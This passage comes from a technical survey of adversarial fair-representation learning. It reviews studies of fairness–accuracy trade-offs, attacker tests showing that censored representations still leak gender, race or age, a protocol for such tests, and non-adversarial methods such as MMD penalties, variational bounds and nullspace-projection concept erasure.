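The choice of people used to train the adversary can also change the fairness criterion. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a gradient reversal layer and an adversary whose only input was the representation. They trained the adversary on a separate, small sample of people from the Adult dataset whose gender was known. The sample contained only high earners, only low earners, or equal numbers of both.

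As the theory predicts, high-earning men and women were treated most equally when the adversary was trained on high earners, and the same pattern held for low earners. Training it on both groups helped on every measure. Beutel and colleagues associate training on both with demographic parity, but the correspondence is exact only if the sample has the same share of high earners in each gender as the population. If the sample instead contains equal numbers of high- and low-earning men and women, hiding gender requires only that the true-positive and false-positive rates add up to the same total for both genders. A perfect predictor would meet this condition but violate demographic parity.

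Samples with equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps much more than samples with the usual two thirds men, and the results varied less over ten repetitions. Accuracy also fell further, so part of the difference may be that the adversary had a stronger effect.

Beutel and colleagues found that knowing the gender of 500 people, 1.5% of the training data, was usually enough to reduce the gaps significantly. This is useful when people are reluctant to state a sensitive attribute or the law restricts its collection.

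In *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) train the task predictor on examples with task labels and the adversary on examples with a known attribute, and the two sets need not overlap. One experiment used 100,000 tweets, each written in a style close to either African American or Standard American English, to train a model to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. In the training data, 80% of the tweets in the African American English style were happy and 80% of those in the Standard American English style were sad. The test data were balanced.

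Knowing the style of 10% of the tweets gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as knowing it for all of them. With 1%, the adversary still reduced the gap in true-positive rates, but accuracy was lower for a given gap. A second experiment, on detecting hate speech, used the author's age as the attribute. Knowing the age for 0.1% of about 31,000 tweets, or roughly 30, gave a trade-off close to that of knowing it for all of them.

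Han, Baldwin and Cohn also trained the adversary for the happy-or-sad task on race labels from the hate speech data. Some of these models halved the gap with little loss of accuracy, though the overall trade-off was worse than with 1% of the labels from the original tweets. Because the hate speech examples have no happy-or-sad labels, the adversary cannot condition on those labels, so it cannot directly target equalized odds or equal opportunity.

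### The label-rate limit for two groups

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) applies the label-rate limit to any predictor that satisfies demographic parity. In its version of the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income, a difference of 19.7 points. Such a predictor's error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 19.7 points, so at least one must be 9.85% or higher.

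This applies even to someone who knows everyone's income. They would satisfy demographic parity with the fewest mistakes by identifying the high-earning men correctly and placing 31% of women in the high-income class as well. Since women make up a third of the records, this misclassifies 6.4% of all people.

If the predictor only approximates demographic parity, the limit falls by the remaining gap in positive rates. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult dataset with increasing weights on the adversary's loss. The table's last column shows the limit calculated from each gap. The gap, sum and limit are in percentage points.

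| Weight λ | Overall error | Gap in positive rates | Sum of men's and women's error rates | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 18.9 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.0 | 27.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 11.3 | 28.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 3.2 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 2.8 | 36.0 | 16.9 |

As Zhao and Gordon say, these results are consistent with their theory, but the limit does not explain the rise in errors. The limit matters most for predictors that are already very accurate, and without an adversary the two error rates here already summed to 27.5 points, more than the 19.7 that exact parity requires. The network could therefore remove most of the gap with little loss of accuracy. Raising λ to 5 reduced the gap by almost 16 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising it from 5 to 50 reduced the gap by only 0.4 points more and lowered accuracy by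 another 3.5 points.

Zhao and Gordon also show that an invariant representation can help equalize the two groups' overall error rates, a criterion called accuracy parity. It can do so only if the best decision rule is similar for both groups and the labels are not too noisy. The effect on Adult was small. Men's and women's error rates differed by 11.5 points without an adversary and by 10.6 to 11.6 points with one. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that accuracy parity, unlike demographic parity, does not rule out a perfect predictor.

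Equalized odds also allows a perfect predictor, because it compares only people with the same label. A perfect predictor has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0% in both groups. The representation may still reveal gender, as long as it reveals no more than the label does.

An imperfect predictor can still lose accuracy under equalized odds, as Zhang and colleagues' did. A theorem by Alexandra Chouldechova, which Zhao and Gordon quote, also shows that if the label rates differ, an imperfect predictor that satisfies equalized odds cannot be equally reliable in both groups, meaning that a given decision is right equally often in each. Under the bank's rule A, 86% of the men who receive a loan repay it, compared with only 63% of the women who receive one.

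### Whether lost accuracy is a harm

These losses in accuracy count every disagreement with the recorded label as an error, which is questionable if the labels are biased. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are suited to a job, but past managers recorded all 50 of the suitable men and only 30 of the suitable women as suitable. A predictor that reproduces these records has perfect measured accuracy but rejects 20 suitable women. A predictor that selects everyone who is suitable, and no one else, satisfies demographic parity but disagrees with the records about those 20 women. Its measured error rates for men and women sum to 0.2, the lower limit under demographic parity when the label rates are 50% and 30%, and all of that error comes from correcting the records.

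*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, acknowledges that accuracy can be a poor measure when the labels are biased. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) cites work showing that fairness constraints can improve overall performance when labels are noisy.

But if the label is the result of a biopsy, a drop in accuracy means missed tumours or unnecessary treatment. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) argues that sacrificing performance in such cases violates the ethical duties to help patients and not to harm them. It favours "fairness without harm", which requires that no group does worse than under ordinary training. Otherwise a method can close a gap between groups by making its predictions worse for the group that was better off.

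Even when the labels are biased, demographic parity does not identify the people who were labeled unfairly. A predictor trained on the managers' files could satisfy the criterion by choosing 20 unsuitable women. Cruz and Hardt note that some researchers would use differences in error rates only to diagnose problems, and that others reject equalizing error rates.

Whether the lost accuracy is a harm depends on how the labels were produced and what the decision is for, and neither can be determined from the data. The incomes in the Adult dataset may be recorded correctly and still reflect unequal pay. The pay gap is relevant to a lender estimating what an applicant can repay, but an employer who used the same predictions to set salaries would perpetuate it.

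### Comparisons with simpler methods

Published results are hard to compare because researchers prepare the data differently. Han, Chi and colleagues list five papers whose reported accuracies on the Adult dataset differ by up to 17 points. For their benchmark, they ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets with shared settings. An adversary that took the prediction as input gave scattered results, and changing its weight did not reliably control the balance between accuracy and fairness. Of all the methods, LAFTR, whose adversary takes the representation as input, had the most stable fairness during training.

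HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute, gave the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy and needs no second network. Its advantage was clearest on tabular data, and it did less well on images.

It is simpler still to train the most accurate model possible, then choose a separate decision threshold for each group so that the error rates match. Cruz and Hardt compared this approach with five fairness methods, training 11,000 models on census and other records. A fairness method can look better just because it starts from a more accurate model, so they first removed the fairness constraint from each model by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, then compared the underlying models. Adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of equalized odds.

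Their comparison included the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, which could make error rates nearly equal but greatly reduced accuracy. The comparison did not include an adversarial method, so it gives no direct evidence about LAFTR. Adjusting thresholds has two disadvantages that LAFTR can avoid. The engineer must know each person's group when making the decision, and the underlying scores still carry information about the group.

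Adversarial training has had mixed results on images. Tan and colleagues compared LAFTR and 12 other methods with carefully tuned ordinary training on seven datasets. LAFTR improved test accuracy for both groups on three datasets and reduced it for both on one. On the other three, it improved accuracy for the group that was already better off and reduced it for the other. RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images and ignores groups, improved test accuracy for both groups on all seven.

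This comparison selects models by their accuracy in each group, which LAFTR is not designed to equalize. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs with age as the sensitive attribute, LAFTR improved the benchmark's score for equalized odds, LAFTR's own criterion, from 86.8 to 93.3 out of 100. But in the group that already had the worse results, the probability of ranking a malignant lesion above a benign one fell from 84.7% to 81.7%.

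*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tests several neural networks that predict performance from student records, and finds almost no adversary weight λ that makes them fairer without losing too much accuracy. At low λ, the difference between men and women in how well the networks ranked students hardly changed. In one network, raising λ to 1 almost removed this difference, but the probability of ranking a successful student above an unsuccessful one fell from 84% to 71%. A simpler method, giving some students more weight in training, had no measurable effect.

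## Testing whether the information is gone

The adversary's error gives only a lower bound on the information in z, so an organisation that shares a censored representation should also test it with an attacker. The test has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder.
2. Run it on people whose sensitive attribute is known, and keep only the representations.
3. Train the attacker to predict the attribute from the representations of some of these people.
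4. Measure its accuracy on the others.

Leakage is the attacker's accuracy above chance, which is 50% for two groups of equal size. Leakage can make decisions unfair. An attacker with a balanced accuracy of 56% makes positive predictions 12 percentage points more often for one group than for the other, so a decision rule using the same representation could have a gap that large.

The attacker's data should be balanced so that the mix of task labels is the same in each group. Suppose that 80% of the happy tweets come from one group and 80% of the sad tweets from the other. An attacker that can detect the mood can then identify the group 80% of the time, even if z reveals nothing else. If each group wrote as many happy tweets as sad ones, knowing the mood would not help, and any accuracy above chance would have to come from other information in z.

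For equalized odds, the attacker should also receive the task label. Suppose the label is a tweet's mood, and let z be 1 if the mood and the author's group, each coded as 0 or 1, are equal, and 0 if they differ. In balanced data, an attacker can learn nothing about the group from z alone, but can determine it from z and the mood together.

### Why an attacker can succeed where the adversary failed

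The adversary has to learn from an encoder that keeps changing, while an attacker learns from a fixed one. In the two-input example of the training game, the encoder's and adversary's weights circle around zero. Twice in each circle, the adversary's weight passes through zero, so the adversary outputs 0.5 for both inputs. The encoder's weight is then about 2.24 in size, so z separates the two domains completely, and an attacker trained at that point would make no mistakes.

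Training can also stop far from the optimum even when a perfect solution exists. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with points in a plane. One group lies around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3), so the sign of the second coordinate reveals the group almost perfectly. The label is 1 if both coordinates have the same sign. An encoder that knows each point's group could reverse both signs for the second group. The two groups would then have the same distribution, and the sign of the first coordinate would give the label. Adversarial training gave unstable results over 100 runs from different random starts, and the share of points whose group could still be recovered rarely fell to 50%.

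Finally, the attacker may be able to compute functions that the adversary cannot. For example, an adversary with a single sigmoid unit cannot detect whether two entries of z are equal. Balunović and colleagues found that several adversarial methods failed against attackers from a different model family than the adversary, such as larger networks.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave the attacker the same design as the adversary, so the attacker cannot have succeeded because it could represent more functions. Their encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a tweet one word at a time and outputs 300 numbers. The task predictor, adversary and attacker each have one hidden layer of 300 units.

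One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, which Elazar and Goldberg had removed. The other was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. The race labels came from an earlier method that estimated race from an author's words and location. These labels distinguish tweets in African American English from tweets in Standard American English, which makes race unusually easy to predict from the text. The gender and age labels came from a manually annotated set of 436 Twitter users. All the data were balanced by task label and attribute.

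The table gives accuracies in per cent. Apart from the 49.0, the adversary's figures are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| Task and hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary used | Adversary during training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 67.4, 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 81.2, 81.5 |
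| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 77.5, 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 50.4 | 57.3 | 74.7, 72.5 |

In the sentiment task, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time after 50 epochs, so training appeared to have succeeded, but the attacker still reached 56.0%. The paper's table lists the difference as 5.0 points, but these figures differ by 7.0. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about 0.5 points, so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Without adversarial training, the attacker scored 64.5%, so the training did remove some of the information. For gender and age, it lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about 2 points.

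The attacker had trained on the same tweets as the adversary, which Elazar and Goldberg consider the hardest case for an attacker. On another 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, its accuracy rose to 59.7%. The encoder had also failed to hide race in its own training tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%, accuracy was 62.2%.

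Elazar and Goldberg ran two further experiments to find the source of the leak. The encoder consists of a table of word vectors and a recurrent network that combines them, so they swapped these parts between a leaky encoder and a better-censored one. With the leaky recurrent network and the censored word vectors, the attacker reached 67.8%. With the censored recurrent network and the leaky word vectors, it reached 59.3%, so most of the leak came from the recurrent network. The word vectors contributed too. Tweets whose race label the attackers consistently predicted correctly contained rarer words than tweets they disagreed on. A rare word's vector receives few updates during training, so the adversary has little chance to change it.

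Even in balanced data, a representation that hides the attribute does not guarantee equalized odds, as the example of mood and group above shows. The proof of the opposite claim in the paper's appendix fails because equal totals for the two groups do not imply that the separate terms for each label are equal.

### Stronger adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to improve the adversary in three ways: giving it more hidden units, raising λ, and training several adversaries at once from different random starts. Each adversary in an ensemble may find different features, so the encoder has to hide more of them. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points. The race results are from the sentiment task, and the gender and age results are from the mention task.

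| Adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 300 units and λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| One, with 500 to 8,000 units | 6.2 to 8.1 | 5.4 to 8.9 | 4.3 to 10.2 |
| One, with λ from 1.5 to 3 | 7.3 to 10.2 | 4.9 to 7.2 | 6.3 to 8.5 |
| Two | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Three | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Neither more units nor a higher λ helped hide race. With λ = 5, the network did not learn the sentiment task. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and task accuracy fell from 64.7% to 63.8%. But with five adversaries the task predictor stayed at chance for the first five epochs, and with ten it never learned the task. The 54.8% is the lowest of 14 results measured on the same 10,000 tweets, so it probably understates the leakage slightly.

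Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary's weights at regular intervals, giving the adversary a head start in training, adding layers, and randomly switching off entries of z. None of these improved on the other methods.

The leak was larger when sentiment was correlated with race in the training data. 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group, and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The attacker's own data remained balanced. The attacker predicted race correctly 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Its accuracy was higher with larger adversaries, between 63.8% and 69.4%. Using two adversaries also raised it, to 70.8%, but using five lowered it to 58.6%. Sentiment accuracy was 79.5% without an adversary, 76.8% with one and 71.5% with five.

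### Attackers on new samples

A year later, Elazar re-examined these results with Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and other colleagues in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They asked whether the attackers had learned general signs of gender and age or only patterns in one collection of tweets. The word "bling", for example, might be associated with one age group in reviews of accessories and another in film reviews.

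They repeated the experiments on gender and age with the mention task, and set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then used the same attackers, without retraining, on text from other sources. Each test set had equal numbers from each group. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in per cent.

| Test data | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary |
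|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 56.8 | 53.7 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 50.9 | 52.6 | – | – |
| Another set of tweets | 51.6 | 50.7 | – | – |
| Blogs | 50.9 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 55.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 50.2 |

The attackers did better than chance within the original collection, even on new authors, but they mostly failed on other texts. This was also true for the uncensored encoder, whose attacker predicted age with 67.9% accuracy in the original collection but at most 51% on the other texts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias the network's decisions on new samples.

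There are exceptions. On blogs, the attacker predicted age with 55.1% accuracy from the censored encoder, compared with 50.6% from the uncensored one. On the new tweets by 100 authors, it predicted gender from the censored encoder with 52.6% accuracy. If those 49,600 tweets were independent, this would be more than 11 standard errors above chance. But they come from only 100 people, and one person who often uses a misleading word can shift hundreds of results. The 53.7% accuracy for new authors in the original collection has the same problem. That collection has up to 1,000 tweets per person, so the 10,000 test tweets could come from as few as ten people.

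The two designs test different things. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested their attackers on tweets from the same collection. This represents someone who has labelled examples from the population under attack, such as a company that receives representations of a bank's customers and already knows the gender of some of them. This is the relevant case for secrecy, because a leak within one collection still reveals information about the people in it.

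Barrett and colleagues' design represents an attacker whose labelled examples all come from a different source than the texts being attacked. It can show whether an attack transfers, but it cannot show that the new representations are free of the attribute. A representation may reveal gender through different features in blogs and in tweets, so an attacker trained on tweets could fail on blogs where one trained on blogs would succeed. Barrett and colleagues did not train new attackers on the other texts or test race, where Elazar and Goldberg found the largest leaks. They describe their results as separate from the main finding that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

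A successful attack does not show that the task predictor uses the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares an image classifier trained on balanced data with others trained on data that linked the label to a sensitive attribute. The balanced classifier was much more accurate for the group with the worst results, but a linear attacker could predict the attribute about equally well from all of them. The attacker test shows what someone else could do with z, so an engineer who wants to know whether existing decisions are fair should measure the decisions themselves.

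### Scenes, faces and records

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, consider a network split between a phone, which computes the representation, and a company's server, which uses it to finish the prediction. The attacker sees the representation but not the original photograph. It can also run the encoder on its own labelled examples, and in these experiments it had half as many as were used to train the encoder. As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the attacker had the same design as the adversary.

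One encoder learned to distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes in Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 types of place. An attacker using its representation identified the exact type, such as a kitchen or a beach, with 31.0% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Adversarial training reduced the attacker's accuracy to 12.6%, while accuracy on the indoor-outdoor task fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%.

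Song and Shmatikov then improved the attack with what they call de-censoring:

1. The attacker trains its own network, without any censoring, to predict the type of place from photographs.
2. It trains a one-layer network to turn the censored representation of a photograph into the features that its own network computes from the same photograph.
3. It trains a classifier on the output of this layer.

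Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 19.7%. The extra layer receives only the censored representation, so it cannot add information about a new photograph, only make the information already there easier to use. The first attacker's accuracy therefore understated the leak. The table shows results for other data, in per cent.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Censored | Censored, after transformation |
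|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | Type of place | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 |
| Gender from a face | Identity (500 people) | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 40.4 |
| Score of a review | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 |
| Charlson score of a patient | Age range | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 |

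Adversarial training barely affected the patient records, where the attacker predicted the age range about as well as before. For identity, the transformed attack on the censored encoder did better than the plain attack on the uncensored one, so the plain attack probably missed information there too. (The paper gives the gain from the transformation as 12.2 points, but its own accuracies differ by 10.1.)

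These leaks are larger than the one Xie and colleagues reported on the same kind of patient records. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the attacker. Xie and colleagues tested with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary they had trained against and can miss information that only a nonlinear classifier would detect.

Stronger censoring did not solve the problem. For identity and tweet authorship, increasing the weight on the adversary reduced task accuracy but lowered the attacker's accuracy only slightly or not at all. For race and review authorship, the attacker became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversary's loss term may have overwhelmed the rest of training.

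An engineer cannot use an adversary if every training example has the same value of the attribute, because the adversary would have nothing to learn from. Song and Shmatikov trained four gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then had an attacker predict race from their representations of faces of four races. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as the 62.2% for an encoder trained on all four races and well above the 42.5% from guessing. The features that helped to recognise gender in one race were apparently general enough to distinguish between races.

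Censoring one layer also leaves information in others. When Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of a gender classifier, someone with a copy of the network could still build a better identity classifier from its earlier layers than from scratch. Censoring an early layer could prevent this, but censoring the first layer at the highest weight tested reduced gender accuracy by 45 points.

### Two tests from 2026

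Recent work shows the same gap between the adversary and a later attacker. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity. The adversary was trained to identify each animal's sex and each sample's tissue, sequencing platform and study. It took five training steps for every two the encoder took, so that it would stay competent.

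During training, the adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true values. But a logistic regression classifier trained afterwards could still recover considerable information about the attributes. Paul and colleagues compared its balanced accuracy with that of the same classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels, which gives the accuracy expected when there is nothing to learn. The classifier's accuracy mostly fell as they raised the adversary's weight, but information remained detectable.

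Their adversary had several layers, so it was expressive enough to find this information, which logistic regression recovered with only a linear boundary. Part of the leak may be unavoidable, however. If one study used mostly old mice, any representation that predicts age also helps to identify that study. Balanced accuracy corrects for group size but not for this link between age and study. Measuring the rest of the leak would require testing the attacker on samples matched by age.

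FairNVT, the method of Tang and colleagues, uses one branch of a network to learn a vector for the task and another to learn a vector for the sensitive attribute. To hide the attribute, it adds random noise to the sensitive vector, joins the result to the task vector, and predicts from the combined vector. Tang and colleagues trained attackers to predict gender from each of these vectors in a network that recognises smiles. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

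| What the attacker receives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensitive vector without noise | 99.0% |
| Task vector | 68.6% |
| Combined vector | 51.7% |
| Combined vector, attacker with 3 hidden layers | 50.8% |
| Combined vector, attacker with 10 hidden layers | 51.1% |
| Combined vector, noise averaged over 5 draws | 62.0% |
| Combined vector, noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.3% |

The 51.7% greatly understates the leak, because the combined vector contains the task vector. An ideal attacker could ignore the noisy half and be right at least 68.6% of the time. The attackers trained on the combined vector did not learn to do this, and adding layers didn't help. Varying only the size of the attacker would have made gender seem well hidden.

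A different attack is to run the same photograph through the network 50 times and average the results, which divides the variance of the noise by 50 and leaves the sensitive vector unchanged. The attacker can then predict gender with 92.3% accuracy. A recipient who gets only one vector per photograph could not do this, but could still discard the noisy half.

### A protocol for testing

These experiments suggest how to run the test so that a failed attack means something.

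1. **Test exactly what the recipient will receive.** *Vectors Are Not Neutral* describes an adversary trained on one vector from a language model that summarizes patients' records. Afterwards, a linear attacker predicted a patient's recorded race from that vector with 20.3% accuracy, where chance for five groups is 20%. From the average of the vectors for all the words in the prompt, which another part of the system might store, it reached about 32%.

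2. **Use new people and balance the data.** The people in the final test should have played no part in training the encoder, the adversary or the attacker. All the records of one person belong on the same side of the split, because an attacker could otherwise recognise the person instead of the attribute. Within each part, every combination of task label and attribute should be equally common.

3. **Train attackers of several strengths.** These should include a linear classifier, a network with the adversary's design, and larger networks or other kinds of classifier. If z has identifiable parts, each part needs its own attacker. A learned transformation is worth trying, as is averaging if the encoder adds noise. The engineer should choose the best attacker on validation data, then measure it once on the test data. Some methods without a trained adversary can guarantee that every linear attacker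 fails, but the stronger ones still need testing.

4. **Check that the attackers work.** The same attackers should also train on the uncensored representation. If they fail there, their failure on the censored one says little. Training them on shuffled labels gives the accuracy to expect when there is no information.

5. **Report the uncertainty.** *Vectors Are Not Neutral* calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole patients, which allows for several records from one person. The 95% interval around the 20.3% runs from 18.8% to 21.9%. Without adversarial pressure the same attacker reached only 23.0%, so the result is consistent both with no leakage and with more than half of the original leakage. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), which tests whether stored audio representations reveal who is speaking, repeats each experiment over several random splits and fixes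 how much speech the attacker has from each speaker. The amount of data belongs in the report too, since an attacker with more of it may succeed.

6. **Repeat the test when the encoder changes.** In the hospital experiment, a nonlinear attacker scored 20.6% after 1,200 training steps and 22.8% after 2,000 steps of the same run. A new random start can also change the result, as the 100 runs by Balunović and colleagues show.

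7. **Try a second population.** Using the old attacker there shows whether an attack transfers. Training a new one shows whether the representation also leaks for those people.

The size of the test set limits how confidently a test can rule out remaining information. With 500 independently sampled people split equally between two groups, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about ±4.4 points. An attacker that scores exactly 50% could therefore have a true accuracy of 54.4%, which would allow a decision rule whose rates of positive decisions differ by almost 9 points between the groups. With 10,000 people, the margin falls to about 1 point and the possible difference to about 2 points. This limit applies only to decision rules that separate the groups no better than the attackers tested.

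## Removing information without a trained adversary

Many of the failures described so far come from training two networks against each other. The adversary can saturate, circle around the solution, or miss information that a new attacker finds. Dropping the separate adversary, as DALN does for speech, still leaves adversarial training, because the task predictor is then trained against the encoder. Other methods avoid adversarial training altogether, either by training the encoder to minimize a fixed formula or by editing its output without changing the encoder itself.

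### Comparing groups with a kernel

The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) measures how far apart two groups of representations are without training a classifier. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two representations are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

MMD² = (average k within group 0) + (average k within group 1) − 2 × (average k between the groups)

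If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

The four-point representation that defeated the single-unit adversary has women at (0,0) and (1,1) and men at (0,1) and (1,0). For γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within each group and 0.368 between the groups, so MMD² is 0.40. Its gradient pulls all four points towards the centre of the square, where the groups would coincide, whereas the adversary provided no gradient. But the result depends on γ, so the engineer has to choose the kernel's width instead of the adversary's size. At γ = 0.01, MMD² is only 0.0001, because with a very wide kernel it reflects little more than the difference between the group means, which are equal here.

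In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) use the MMD as a penalty. Their encoder receives the input x and the sensitive attribute s, and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution from which the network samples z. A decoder reconstructs x from z and s. Because the decoder already has s, z does not need to encode it, and another penalty keeps z close to a standard normal distribution. Information about s can still leak into z if s is correlated with the task label, so they add the MMD between the groups' values of z to the loss. Comparing every pair in a batch is slow, so they approximate the kernel with 500 random features and compare the groups' averages.

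Their method had higher target accuracy than DANN on nine of the twelve Amazon review tasks, and its average across all twelve was 78.4% against DANN's 76.3%. The MMD may not account for all of the improvement, because the decoder also learns from the unlabelled target reviews. On the face photographs under different lighting, a linear attacker predicted the lighting with 56.5% accuracy, and the network recognised the person with 84.6%. Xie and colleagues later trained a network against an adversary and reached 89% on recognising the person with about the same leakage, so a fixed distance does not always give a better trade-off than a trained adversary.

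### An upper bound on the information

An adversary's loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information I(Z;S). In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Daniel Moyer and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. Their encoder takes only x as input and adds random noise to its output.

1. By the rules of mutual information, I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S) + I(Z;S|X). The last term is zero, because once x is known, z depends only on the noise.
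2. The middle term, I(Z;X|S), equals H(X|S) − H(X|Z,S). Substituting it gives I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − H(X|S) + H(X|Z,S).
3. Train a decoder to reconstruct x from z and s, and let R be its cross-entropy. No decoder can have a cross-entropy below H(X|Z,S), so

I(Z;S) ≤ I(Z;X) + R − H(X|S)

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The encoder and decoder jointly minimize the other two terms and the task loss. The first term rewards compressing z, and the second rewards keeping the information the decoder needs beyond s.

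Suppose x consists of two independent random bits, a person's gender s and an unrelated fact u, and measure information in bits. Then H(X|S) is 1. If z contains only u, I(Z;X) is 1 and a good decoder makes no errors, so the bound is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If z contains both bits, the bound is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. A decoder that has not learned to use z would have R = 1 in the first case, and the bound would be 1. This bound is loose but still valid, whereas a badly trained adversary would underestimate how much information z contains about s.

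Nobody knows H(X|S) for real records, so the engineer can lower the bound but usually cannot calculate its value. I(Z;X) is also hard to compute, so Moyer and colleagues replace it with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's output distributions for pairs of inputs. This divergence has a simple formula for normal distributions, and computing the average takes time proportional to the square of the batch size.

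They compared their method with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and with Xie and colleagues' adversarial design, and trained new attackers on each. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Adult: attacker on gender | Adult: income | German credit: attacker on age | German credit: credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 67.5 | 75.2 | 72.5 | 69.5 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 88.2 | 84.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
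| Adversary | 88.8 | 83.1 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| Variational bound | 77.6 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

On Adult, the bound halved the leakage without losing accuracy on income, but it left the attacker 10 points above the baseline. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, too few to separate the methods clearly. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had published. Their copy of the adversarial method got stuck in local minima, so poor training may explain part of its deficit.

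### Projecting out directions

The kernel penalty and the variational bound both require training the encoder. An engineer who has only the vectors from a finished language model can instead use **concept erasure**, which applies a function to each vector to remove the attribute. The simplest erasers are linear and are designed to stop only linear attackers, which predict the attribute from a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

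Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the attribute.
2. Subtract from every z its component along w, so that this classifier gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than chance.

In GloVe, a set of vectors that represent single words, a linear classifier could at first separate words associated with men from words associated with women without error. After 35 rounds of removal, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

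INLP often removes more directions than necessary. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) therefore fix the number of directions in advance and look for those whose removal most increases the loss of the best linear classifier. Their method, RLACE, is still a game with an adversary, but one player can only choose a projection and the other can only choose a linear classifier. To make the search easier, they allow mixtures of projections. They describe the resulting game as convex–concave, but the classifier's loss is convex in the projection, and the player choosing the projection is trying to maximize that loss, so the usual convergence theorems for convex–concave games do not apply.

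The method worked well in practice. The experiment used BERT, a pretrained language model, to represent short biographies and predicted each person's profession from these representations. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Representation | New gender classifier | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| with INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
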